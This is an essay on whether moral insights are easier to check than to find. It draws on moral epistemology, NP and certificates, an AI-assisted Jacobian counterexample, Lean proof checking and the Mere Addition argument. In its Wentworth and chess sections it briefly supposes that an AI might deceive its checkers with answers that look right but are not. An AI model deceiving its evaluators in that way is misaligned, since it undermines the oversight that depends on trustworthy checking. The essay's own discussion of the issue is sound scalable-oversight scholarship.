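# Whether Moral Insights Are Easier to Verify than to Discover

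## What it means to find a moral insight and to check one

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but confirming that a finished grid obeys the rules takes a minute. The generator–verifier gap is the difference in effort or skill between producing a correct answer and checking one that somebody else presents. The gap can be very wide in mathematics. It is less clear whether ethics has one, that is, whether people can tell that a moral argument, a counterexample or a new principle is right when they could not have come up with it themselves.

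Take a woman who has eaten meat all her life and has sometimes wondered, without getting anywhere, whether she should. The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills uses a case much like this one: Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks whether it is acceptable to put the question to a friend, trust what she says and act on it. Suppose that the friend offers an argument along with her answer:

1. It is wrong to cause an animal serious suffering for the sake of a pleasure one could easily do without.
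2. People who buy factory-farmed chicken for its taste cause an animal serious suffering for the sake of a pleasure they could easily do without.
3. So people who buy factory-farmed chicken for its taste do something wrong.

The woman had never thought of the matter this way and doubts that she ever would have. She now has to decide whether the argument is right.

### Validity, soundness and intuition

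Lines 1 and 2 are the premises, the claims the argument starts from, and line 3 is the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true.

The woman can check validity without holding any view about animals. If she replaces "buy factory-farmed chicken for its taste" with a nonsense phrase in lines 2 and 3, line 3 still follows. Soundness is harder to check because she has to judge whether each premise is true, a step called premise acceptance. Line 2 is mostly a factual claim. It depends on how the birds live, whether chickens can suffer, and whether one customer's purchase affects what happens on a farm. She can rely on people who know more about these matters than she does. As Hills notes,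 nobody disputes that it is fine to trust a friend about whether animals can suffer.

Line 1 is different, because any further argument she asked for in its favour would have moral premises of its own, and sooner or later she will reach a claim that she accepts or rejects because of how it strikes her. Philosophers call this kind of judgement a moral intuition, meaning a judgement about a case or a principle that seems true without being inferred from anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* gives an abstract example: if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. This seems true to most people without any argument, and many philosophers count that as some support for the claim.

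Philosophers disagree about what an intuition is, and the answer affects how much work it takes to check a moral insight. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two notions in the literature. An intuition may be an intellectual seeming, which is close to a perception, or a considered conviction. The British philosopher W. D. Ross tended to treat it as the latter when he compared the moral convictions of thoughtful people to the observations of natural science. A seeming comes in a moment, but a considered conviction takes reflection, so a checker who needs one may still have to do much of the finder's work.

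### The forms an insight can take

Many moral insights come in forms other than arguments. One is the counterexample, a single case that shows a general principle to be false, provided the verdict on the case is right. Suppose the woman had believed that only creatures able to reason matter morally, and her friend replied that newborn babies cannot reason. To check this counterexample, she has to confirm that the principle excludes babies and then decide whether babies matter. She might have held the principle for twenty years without thinking of babies, but the check takes her a few seconds, so of all the forms, this one looks most like the sudoku.

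A general principle, such as the claim that equal suffering counts equally whoever feels it, is much less likely to be easier to verify than to discover. However many cases it fits, one more could refute it, and the checker has to think up the difficult cases to test it on. This search for counterexamples may well be harder than stating the principle.

When someone judges a particular case, for example that it would be wrong to drive past this injured dog, there may be nothing to check except the case itself. If they reached the verdict by looking at the situation and seeing what mattered in it, a checker can do little except look too, so checking takes about as much effort as finding. It takes even less effort to produce a correct verdict without knowing that it is correct, since anyone who tosses a coin between "wrong" and "permissible" will do so half the time.

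An insight can also be a new moral concept. A concept is neither true nor false, so checking one means asking whether it picks out something that matters morally and whether people who have grasped it can then apply it. Hills quotes the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism and racism but is bad at identifying them unless they are egregious. When women explain to him why subtler conduct is sexist, he sometimes sees that they are right and sometimes cannot see the force of their reasons. He is also bad at applying the word to the next subtle case.

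Peter is a philosopher's example and doesn't prove anything about how common his condition is, but most readers will have met someone like him. He shows that, even for a single concept, checking a judgement can be easier than finding it in some cases and not in others. When an explanation works on him, he can check a judgement he could not have made, but otherwise he can neither make it nor check it.

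He also lacks skill, and another month of thinking alone might not have helped. A patient person who could have worked out the chicken argument in a year, and can check it in ten minutes, faces only a gap in effort. Checking can also take little skill but a lot of effort. Testing a principle against any one case may take only ordinary judgement, but nobody finishes testing it against every case. The gap between finding and checking may therefore exist for counterexamples but not for verdicts, or for one checker but not another, so a single answer for all of ethics is unlikely.

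### Checking, persuasion and recognition

A check is useful only if its result depends on whether the answer is right. If line 3 had not followed from the premises, or line 1 had been false, a good check would have had a fair chance of revealing the error.

Persuasion is a change of mind, whatever its cause. The woman might change her mind because her friend speaks well, or because she has seen photographs of a poultry shed. The photographs may be good evidence for line 2, but her friend's fluency isn't evidence. A useful test is whether a bad argument, delivered in the same way, would have persuaded her just as much. People can also approve an argument without being persuaded by it. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), one reader commends the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's points about AI-written papers that a human instigator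 has merely "nodded-through".

Recognition is easy to confuse with checking because it feels like agreement. The woman may assent to line 1 because her mother used to say something similar, or to line 3 because she already half believed it. Familiarity is a sign that she has met a thought before, but many familiar moral thoughts in slave-owning societies were false. A moral claim that is both new and true will probably sound odd to the first people who hear it, so a checker who goes by familiarity will do worst on the claims that would teach her something.

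### Understanding and deference

Someone can check an argument correctly and still not understand very well why its conclusion is true. Hills gives the most detailed account of the difference. Let p be a moral claim, here that buying factory-farmed chicken for its taste is wrong, and let q be the reason for it, that doing so causes serious suffering for the sake of a dispensable pleasure. To understand why p, on her account, a person must judge that p is true and that q is why, and must be able, in the right circumstances, to do six things:

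- follow someone else's explanation of why p
- explain why p in her own words
- draw the conclusion p from the information that q
- draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′ (about fur, for instance)
- supply q when given p
- supply q′ when given p′

Checking uses the ability to follow an explanation, while giving the reason unprompted, both in this case and in a similar one, is much closer to what a finder does. Peter has the first ability on the list some of the time and mostly lacks the ones that involve new cases. If Hills is right, a person can go from ignorance to a correct, well-checked belief and still lack understanding, which has to come from practice. She adds that this kind of understanding differs even from knowing why p, since someone might know the reason in one case and be unable to apply it to the next.

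Other philosophers would draw this distinction differently. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that an account based on giving and following explanations cannot explain how much first-hand experience contributes to it. On Sliwa's view, a woman who sees for herself that line 1 is true is already exercising moral understanding, even if she would explain it poorly. But if experience can teach a person what no explanation conveys, some moral claims may be hard to check for anyone who lacks that experience, however clearly the finder sets out the reasons.

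Someone who defers to another person's moral view doesn't check the argument for it. If the friend had said only that eating animals is wrong, and the woman had taken her word for it, she would have been relying on what Hills calls pure moral testimony, a moral claim that comes without supporting reasons. Hills contrasts this with taking advice and critically assessing it, which everyone accepts and which amounts to checking. Similarly, a doctor prescribes a drug because of the evidence that it works, and the patient takes it because the doctor said so. Both act sensibly, but only the doctor is responding to the facts about the drug.

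Many philosophers find it odd to defer to others on moral questions but not on medical ones. Robert Hopkins, quoted in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, grants that testimony might make moral knowledge available but holds that people should not rely on it, because they ought to grasp for themselves why a moral claim is true. Hills describes a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right to do so. In her view, his action lacks moral worth because he does not act for the reasons that make it right. She accepts some deference, since children may need it, as may adults whose judgement is too biased or flawed. Jones likewise thinks that Peter should have taken the women's word.

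Someone who defers on a moral question still has to check whether the speaker is reliable. This is hard because there are no accredited moral experts, and people who seem equally thoughtful disagree. Hills replies that the speaker doesn't have to be right about every moral question, only to have the experience and good judgement to be right about this one, and that such a person may not be so hard to find. That is reasonable for Peter, who knows that the women have experience he lacks. It helps less when someone is choosing between two confident friends, because deciding which of them has good moral judgement is itself a moral assessment.

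In practice people mix these methods. The woman might work through the logic herself, accept line 2 on a vet's word and consult her own intuition about line 1. Relying on the vet doesn't weaken her check, but if she also took line 1 on trust, she would leave the argument's moral content unchecked.

### What a correct check would establish

The standard for a valid argument is the same on every view of what makes moral claims true, but what it means to accept a premise differs between those views.

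Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. If realism is correct, a successful check of the chicken argument establishes a fact that would hold even if everybody denied it. The checker's intuitions must then be evidence about something beyond herself, and they could all be wrong together. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that careful reflection may only make a person's beliefs more consistent, so someone who started with mistaken beliefs would remain mistaken. A realist therefore cannot treat consistency as proof that an answer is correct.

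The main rival views make moral truth depend on human attitudes. If it depends on the attitudes people actually have, checking is easier, because the woman is well placed to know what she cares about. But she then learns only what follows from her own values, and someone with different values could check the same argument just as competently and reject it. More often, philosophers who hold such views appeal to idealised attitudes, meaning what people would value if they were fully informed and had thought things through. Her present agreement is then only some evidence of what she would think under those conditions.

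Bentham's Bulldog suggests that moral truth of this kind would be easier for an AI to establish, since what people would care about in some hypothetical situation can be verified. That seems too optimistic, because nobody has ever been fully informed, so nobody can run the test, and people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about which changes to a person count as improvements. Bentham's Bulldog also argues, more soundly, that nobody can verify whether moral facts reduce to idealised attitudes, so the attitude-based view does not remove the difficulty.

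It is also possible that no moral claim is true. A checker could then still confirm that an argument is valid or that a set of beliefs is consistent, but no argument for a moral conclusion would be sound.

### The dispute about AI and philosophy

AI systems can now produce moral arguments in quantity, so the old question of whether people can check moral arguments they could not have written now matters in practice. If they can, they can learn from an AI system without deferring to it. Some AI researchers think they can. Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Bentham's Bulldog applies the idea to philosophy, saying it is easier to know that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level.

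The remark about Parfit is surely true, but it concerns the quality of his work. Readers can see how careful his distinctions are and how hard his objections are to answer, but philosophers who admire him for this still disagree about whether his conclusions are correct. Bentham's Bulldog similarly concedes that the ideal Kantian, who bases ethics on duty, might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, who bases it on welfare. At most one of them can be right where they conflict. A committee of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves is due to face this difficulty when judging the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which set a submission deadline of 31 October 2026. The judges can rank the essays by skill without agreeing on which reach true conclusions.

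Others doubt that philosophy is easy enough to evaluate. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, treats telling good arguments from merely persuasive ones as an unsolved philosophical problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, raises the possibility that ethics is especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other research that experiments or formal proofs can't settle.

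## Why mathematical answers are often easier to check than to find

The number 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. One way to find them is to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first that divides it evenly is the twenty-third prime, 83, which gives 97. Confirming the answer takes a single multiplication, 83 × 97.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. If a 600-digit number has two prime factors of 300 digits each, finding them by trial division takes more than 10²⁹⁰ attempts. Checking their product by long multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

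There is a faster way to factorise 8,051 than trial division. Anyone who notices that it equals 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can rewrite it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which is 83 × 97. The gap between finding and checking therefore depends on the best known method of finding, and a better method may shrink it. Nobody has proved that factorising large numbers has to be slow.

### Certificates and the class NP

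A certificate is something short that accompanies an answer and lets a checker confirm it without repeating the search. If the question is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, the answer is yes and the certificate is 83. Computer scientists use certificates to define NP, a class of yes-or-no problems. A problem belongs to NP if there is a checking procedure that meets these requirements:

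- When the answer is yes, at least one certificate passes the check.
- When the answer is no, every supposed certificate fails.
- The length of the certificate and the number of steps in the check grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

The definition does not specify how to find the certificate. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve without a certificate, within the same kind of limit on steps. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. It has been open since 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*), and mathematicians have proved that several families of techniques cannot settle it.

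Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP, and so are many scheduling and routing problems. If P and NP turned out to be the same, all of these problems could be solved fairly quickly, and the general claim that checking is easier than finding would lose most of its support. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists expect the classes to differ. Nobody had published a proof by late November 2026, but the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month that he felt, for the first time, that one was not far off.

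A proof either way might not settle whether a particular problem is hard in practice. If P and NP differ, some problems in NP are hard in their worst cases, but factorisation might not be one of them. If P and NP are the same, the methods that count as quick might still be too slow to use. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that in that case almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

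### A counterexample that fits in a social media post

In July 2026 an AI system helped produce an unusually clear example of an answer that is easier to check than to find. The example concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These are rules that turn one point in space into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant is a number, calculated at each point, that measures how the map stretches or squashes the space just around that point. If the determinant is zero, the map flattens space there. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map will send every point back to where it started.

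Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* traces the two-dimensional version to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and the general version to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. Several mathematicians announced proofs, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, and other people found subtle errors in each. The general version stood for 87 years. Then on 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It is a map in three dimensions that sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

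- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A checker has two things to compute, one of which is the determinant. The checker differentiates each of the three expressions with respect to x, y and z, arranges the nine results in a grid and takes its determinant. At the point (0, 0, 0) the rows of the grid are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is −2. Elsewhere the entries are more complicated, but when the checker multiplies everything out, every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2.

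The checker also has to confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. Setting x and y to zero shows that (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4. The other two coordinates are zero. No inverse map could send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both points, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is therefore false in every higher dimension too, though the two-dimensional version remains open.

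A student who has taken multivariable calculus could do all of this by hand. A computer does it faster, and Quantum Calculus' post *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes short code for doing so. Formal checks appeared the same day. A day later, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published another formal check, covering every dimension from three upwards, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

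Finding the map was harder. The determinant of a map like this could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant one, and all of them had to vanish. A general polynomial in three variables of the same degree as the map has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The mathematician Terence Tao makes this comparison in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, although verifying it is extremely quick.

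The history of the conjecture also shows that the gap between finding and checking an answer depends on which answer is true. A single map would have been enough to disprove the conjecture, whereas a proof had to cover all such maps, and only experts who could spot a subtle error could check it.

### Proof checkers

Long proofs can be easy to check too, if a computer does the checking. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write statements and proofs so fully that nothing is left to the reader's judgement. A small program, the kernel, then tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, because it will reject an invalid step even if the person or AI model that wrote the proof was careless or dishonest.

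The largest trial of this arrangement came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A team of referees could spend their careers reading a document that long.

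The machines took about a day to check the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one kernel, written independently of Lean's own, checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Using several kernels matters because a bug in one could let a false step through, and programs that different people wrote in different languages are unlikely to share the same bug. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

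People still had to judge whether the formula at the end of all this code correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. A kernel can't settle that, because it would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The statement of the hypothesis is short, and it was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had examined it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib version. Proof checkers therefore still require some human judgement, but people have to judge only a few lines instead of 17 million.

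### When every case has to be right

A teacher can confirm that a school timetable has no clashes by reading through it. The claim that no clash-free timetable is possible for the school is about every possible timetable. A single clash-free timetable would refute it, but nobody knows of a kind of short, easily checked proof that would confirm such claims for every school, and most computer scientists expect that there isn't one.

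Mathematicians can confirm many claims about infinitely many cases. A checker can establish with a page or two of algebra that the determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 at every point in space, because the same formula describes all the points. Without a common formula, checking cases one at a time may settle very little. Monash Lens reports that computer calculations had confirmed the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture for polynomials up to degree 100, but this leaves all higher degrees unchecked. General moral principles look more like the timetable than the determinant, since no formula generates all the situations to which a principle might apply.

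John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes the more radical objection that the appeal to NP is close to circular, because NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check and so can't show that answers in general are easy to check. His example is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes running. This is trivial, since a program that prints one word will do, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts. Checking may therefore be impossible for someone who has to handle any program, even though finding an answer was trivial.

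Some readers replied that a checker can reject answers that are hard to check. A client who wants a program that halts can ask for a proof that it does, and send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow. The simplest programs that halt are easy to check because they contain no loops. Others objected that Wentworth compares finding some program that halts with deciding whether a given program halts, which are different problems. When the finder and the checker face the same problem, checking need never be harder than finding, because the checker can ignore the finder's work and solve the problem from scratch.

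The number 8,051 illustrates both replies. Someone can multiply 83 by 97, announce only that the result has exactly two prime factors, and leave the checker to factorise it. If they also provide 83 and 97, the checker no longer has to search for the factors.

Wentworth answered that the trouble comes from people who want to fool the checker. They will choose a program that looks certain to halt but doesn't, and rejecting obscure programs doesn't prevent this. His critics expected that someone else could point out the trick, and that a flaw, such as a security hole in software, is usually easy to confirm once pointed out. This is true of individual flaws, but confirming each reported flaw doesn't show that none remain, because the absence of flaws is again a claim about every case.

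The replies seem right about programs, because someone who knows that a program halts can usually explain why. But they make the gap between finding and checking depend on the proof that comes with the answer, so they are less reassuring in a subject where people who find answers often can't prove them.

### Chess and philosophy

A good chess player may be able to do little more than assert that a move is best. To confirm it, a checker has to consider every reply the opponent could make, find a good answer to each, consider every reply to those answers, and so on, which is what the player had to do to find the move. A typical position also has only thirty or forty legal moves, so anyone who could check whether a move is best could find the best one by checking them all. Finding the best move therefore takes at most about forty times as much work as checking one, a much smaller gap than for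 a 600-digit number. For chess generalized to boards of any size, computer scientists have proved that both tasks are outside P.

Some chess claims are still easy to check. If the solution to a newspaper puzzle is checkmate in two moves, the reader only has to follow each defence for a move or so to confirm it. Checking is hard when the tree of possible replies is large.

Some people in debates about AI and philosophy have proposed that philosophy is structured like chess. On this view, an argument is good only if every objection to it has an answer, every objection to that answer has an answer, and so on without limit. Anyone checking an argument would have to explore the same tree of objections as the person who devised it, so checking the argument would be little or no easier than finding it.

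One critic replied that a claim whose only support is that somebody tried all the alternatives would not be very useful, because nobody could generalise from it. The critic added that people can usually confirm the knowledge they build on with less effort than it took to acquire. A defender of the proposal offered photographs of Neptune's moons as an exception, since checking them would take another space probe. The critic answered that astronomers can point telescopes at the moons or predict their positions from physical law. The defender objected that people believe the close-up pictures because a probe has no motive to deceive them, and that they might not be able to assume this about an AI.

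The critic is right about much of science. But the easy check on Neptune's moons works because there is a second way to establish the same fact, and it is not at all clear that moral claims have one. Further argument may be the only way to check an ethical argument, as in the chess proposal.

The comparison with chess is still imperfect. An answer to one philosophical objection often answers many others that rest on the same mistake, so the tree of objections and replies may be much smaller than it looks. But chess has rules that determine when a game is over and who has won, while two philosophers can agree on every step of an exchange and still disagree about whether the last objection succeeded, so even a complete tree would not settle their disagreement.

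### Conditions for a gap

The cases with a wide gap share some features that the others lack:

- **Fixed rules.** Competent checkers who follow the rules get the same result. Mathematicians sometimes dispute an axiom, but they can still agree on what follows from it.
- **A short certificate.** The finder can hand over something that spares the checker the search. How short it has to be depends on the checker, since 17 million lines are too many for a person but not for a computer.
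- **Less skill.** The checker can do the work without the abilities that the finder needed. A child can multiply 83 by 97, and a student can confirm a counterexample that eluded professional mathematicians for decades.

These features don't always occur together. Chess has fixed rules, but in general the claim that a move is best has no short certificate. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose is much shorter than the search that led to it, but a referee may need nearly as much skill as its author, because the author has left out the steps that seemed obvious. Such gaps are how the failed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture could look convincing at first. Writing a proof out in Lean removes the need for a skilled referee but makes the proof much longer.

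An answer can also lack all three features and still be correct. The absence of a gap means only that checking won't be cheap.

### What a correct answer leaves out

AI has recently given mathematicians reason to ask how much a checked answer is worth. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that AI companies harm the subject by treating its famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that if correct answers come without this process, the ideas will never become part of mathematics.

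In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, also accepts the distinction between understanding why a theorem is true and knowing that it is. He uses it to criticize the profession, whose institutions have rewarded people for the number of results they publish. Neither disputes that someone can know a theorem is true without knowing why, and Hills makes the same point about moral claims.

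Many mathematicians were in that position two months later with the Riemann hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of AI models. Its 22 November version reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright.

Understanding came sooner for the Jacobian counterexample. Within two days Tao had explained why three points should land in the same place (the third is (−1, 3/2, 13/2)). A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear ones, so there are three ways to split it into a linear polynomial and a quadratic one. Multiplying the two parts gives the same cubic each time, and the map is a disguised version of this multiplication. To get the counterexample, Tao has to restrict the multiplication to a three-dimensional slice, and only one type of slice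 works. He can confirm this by calculation but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

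## Valid steps and disputed premises in moral arguments

The steps of a moral argument can be as easy to check as a multiplication. For example, a famous argument in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has only three premises, yet philosophers have debated for more than forty years whether to accept its conclusion. The argument belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

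### The Mere Addition argument

Suppose that a number can measure a person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and any life above 0 is worth living. Here are three possible populations:

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 10, and 10 more at 4 | 140 | 7 |
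| B | The same 20 people as in A+, all at 8 | 160 | 8 |

The argument runs as follows:

1. A+ is at least as good as A.
2. B is better than A+.
3. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.
4. So B is better than A.

Parfit calls the change from A to A+ mere addition, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and leaves everyone else as they were. It is hard to see how that could make things worse. From A+ to B, ten people lose 2 each and the other ten gain 4 each, so the total and average both rise and the inequality disappears. Premise 3 is a form of transitivity, which also holds for comparisons such as "taller" and "heavier".

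Someone who has never read any philosophy can check the logic. Line 4 follows from the premises whatever A, A+ and B are, and it would still follow if "taller" replaced "better" and "at least as tall" replaced "at least as good". The arithmetic takes only a minute to check, but it shows only that B contains more welfare than A+, spread more equally. Premise 2 adds the moral claim that this makes B better.

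Repeating the argument makes it more troubling. Adding 20 people at 3.2 to B and then bringing all 40 to 6.4 raises the total from 160 to 224 and then to 256, so the same reasons apply as before. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a fifth. Ten rounds from A, there are 10,240 people at about 1.07. After twenty, there are about 10.5 million people at about 0.12, and by transitivity this is better than A.

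The argument works the same way if A starts with ten billion people instead of ten. It then leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Cato, Castro and colleagues quote Parfit's original wording in a joint statement about the conclusion.

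Repeating the argument requires stronger premises. They must be general principles that hold in every round, whereas the first version needed them to hold only for A, A+ and B. A checker could accept the first round and reject the fifteenth, but would then have to explain what had changed.

### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a premise

If an argument is valid, you can't consistently accept all its premises and deny its conclusion, but you can still either accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Parfit hoped to find a theory that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who shares his reaction can argue, just as validly as in the original argument, that since the conclusion is false and follows from the premises, at least one premise is false. This is a reversal, which means rejecting a premise of a valid argument because its conclusion seems more clearly false than the premise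 seems true.

That leaves four consistent responses, and Dickens (2026), in *Population ethics is a big deal*, names philosophers who have taken the first and the last of them:

- Accept the conclusion, as Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer do.
- Reject premise 1. People who judge a population by its average welfare will do this, because the average falls from 10 to 7. They then have to say that adding people who are glad to be alive, at no cost to anyone, can make the world worse.
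- Reject premise 2. Someone might think that the best lives have a value that no gains lower down can replace. But the worse-off people in A+ gain twice as much as the others lose.
- Reject premise 3, as Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels do.

A fairly natural view leads to denying transitivity, even though the denial sounds desperate. On this view, comparisons between two outcomes should count only the people who exist in both. Only the original ten exist in both A and A+, and they are equally well off in each, so the outcomes are equally good. All twenty people exist in both A+ and B, and their total welfare is 20 higher in B, so B is better than A+. But only the original ten exist in both A and B, and their total is 20 lower in B, so A is better than B. Michael Plant, who is sympathetic to a view of this kind, made a similar point in a comment on Dickens's post. He was happy to redistribute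 welfare within a fixed population, but not to create new people and then make the existing ones worse off.

Dickens's post introduces an online quiz that asks 13 to 17 questions about cases like these and reports which answers contradict each other. Two readers each reported no contradictions and one unpopular implication, the Repugnant Conclusion. Another reported no contradictions but six unpopular implications, and said he preferred all six to the Repugnant Conclusion. The quiz could check whether each person's answers were consistent, but it could not show whose answers were right.

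In one tiny survey, respondents tended to find the premises of a moral argument convincing but doubt its conclusion. Grilo (2022), in *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, how likely they thought it was that the conclusion and each of three premises for it were true. Between six and fourteen people answered each question. The median answers ranged from 85.5% to 98% for the premises, but the median was 27.5% for the conclusion.

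If one person gave all those answers, they would be making a mistake that anyone could check. Each premise would have at most a 14.5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one was false could not exceed 43.5%, and the conclusion would have to be at least 56.5% likely. The medians come from different people, so perhaps no individual made this mistake. Someone who did could correct it by becoming either more confident in the conclusion or less confident in a premise.

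### Ethics in a proof checker

Computer scientists have used software that checks mathematical proofs to test several moral arguments. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, on the Mere Addition argument. They entered premises 1 and 2 and the claim that A is better than B. When they added transitivity, one of Isabelle's tools derived a contradiction. When they left it out, another tool found a model with three possible worlds in which all three claims hold.

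Philosophers had already worked this much out by hand. Parent and Benzmüller then tried weaker conditions in place of transitivity. One of them, acyclicity, only forbids circles in which every outcome is strictly better than the next. It removes the contradiction because it allows A to be better than B, B better than A+, and A+ exactly as good as A, a circle that includes a tie. Another condition relaxes transitivity only for differences too small to notice, and the contradiction remains. Parent and Benzmüller present the weaker conditions as less extreme than giving up transitivity. They leave it to philosophers to decide whether any of this makes the Repugnant Conclusion more or less attractive.

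Their summary slightly overstates the results they verified. They write that a third condition, quasi-transitivity, removes the contradiction whichever definition of "best" one uses, but their results show that under one definition it does so only if there are infinitely many possible worlds. People still have to check English descriptions of the formulas, because Isabelle checks only the formulas themselves.

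A more ambitious project addressed a whole ethical theory. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts is committed to respecting other people's rights. He reasoned that an agent who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. Pursuing any purpose requires freedom and well-being, so the agent must regard these as necessary goods and claim a right to them. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. Gewirth called this the Principle of Generic Consistency.

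Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote the argument out in Isabelle. They confirmed that their premises are consistent and that Gewirth's conclusion follows from them, which a laptop can verify in under a second. To get that far, they had to supply two premises that Gewirth had left out and amend a third:

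- If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and it is possible, then it ought to come about.
- Somebody successfully interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not possible.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. This replaces the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can".

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they fixed as minor and say they do not aim to defend Gewirth. But the premise about goodness is a substantial ethical claim, because it takes the agent from valuing something to having an obligation. Critics had long objected to roughly this step in Gewirth's argument. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something does not give a person a right to it.

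The premise about interference is also odd because it is an "if and only if" claim, which implies that whenever somebody cannot have well-being, somebody else is interfering with it. That is false of a person with an incurable disease. Isabelle still accepts the premise because it checks only whether conclusions follow from premises. Its users have to notice false premises themselves, though this is easier once the premises are written out.

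The program doesn't need a definition of well-being, either. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) explain in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* that the formal version treats "freedom and well-being" and "good" as uninterpreted symbols. Only the axioms give these symbols any meaning. One axiom states that an agent always needs freedom and well-being to act on any purpose.

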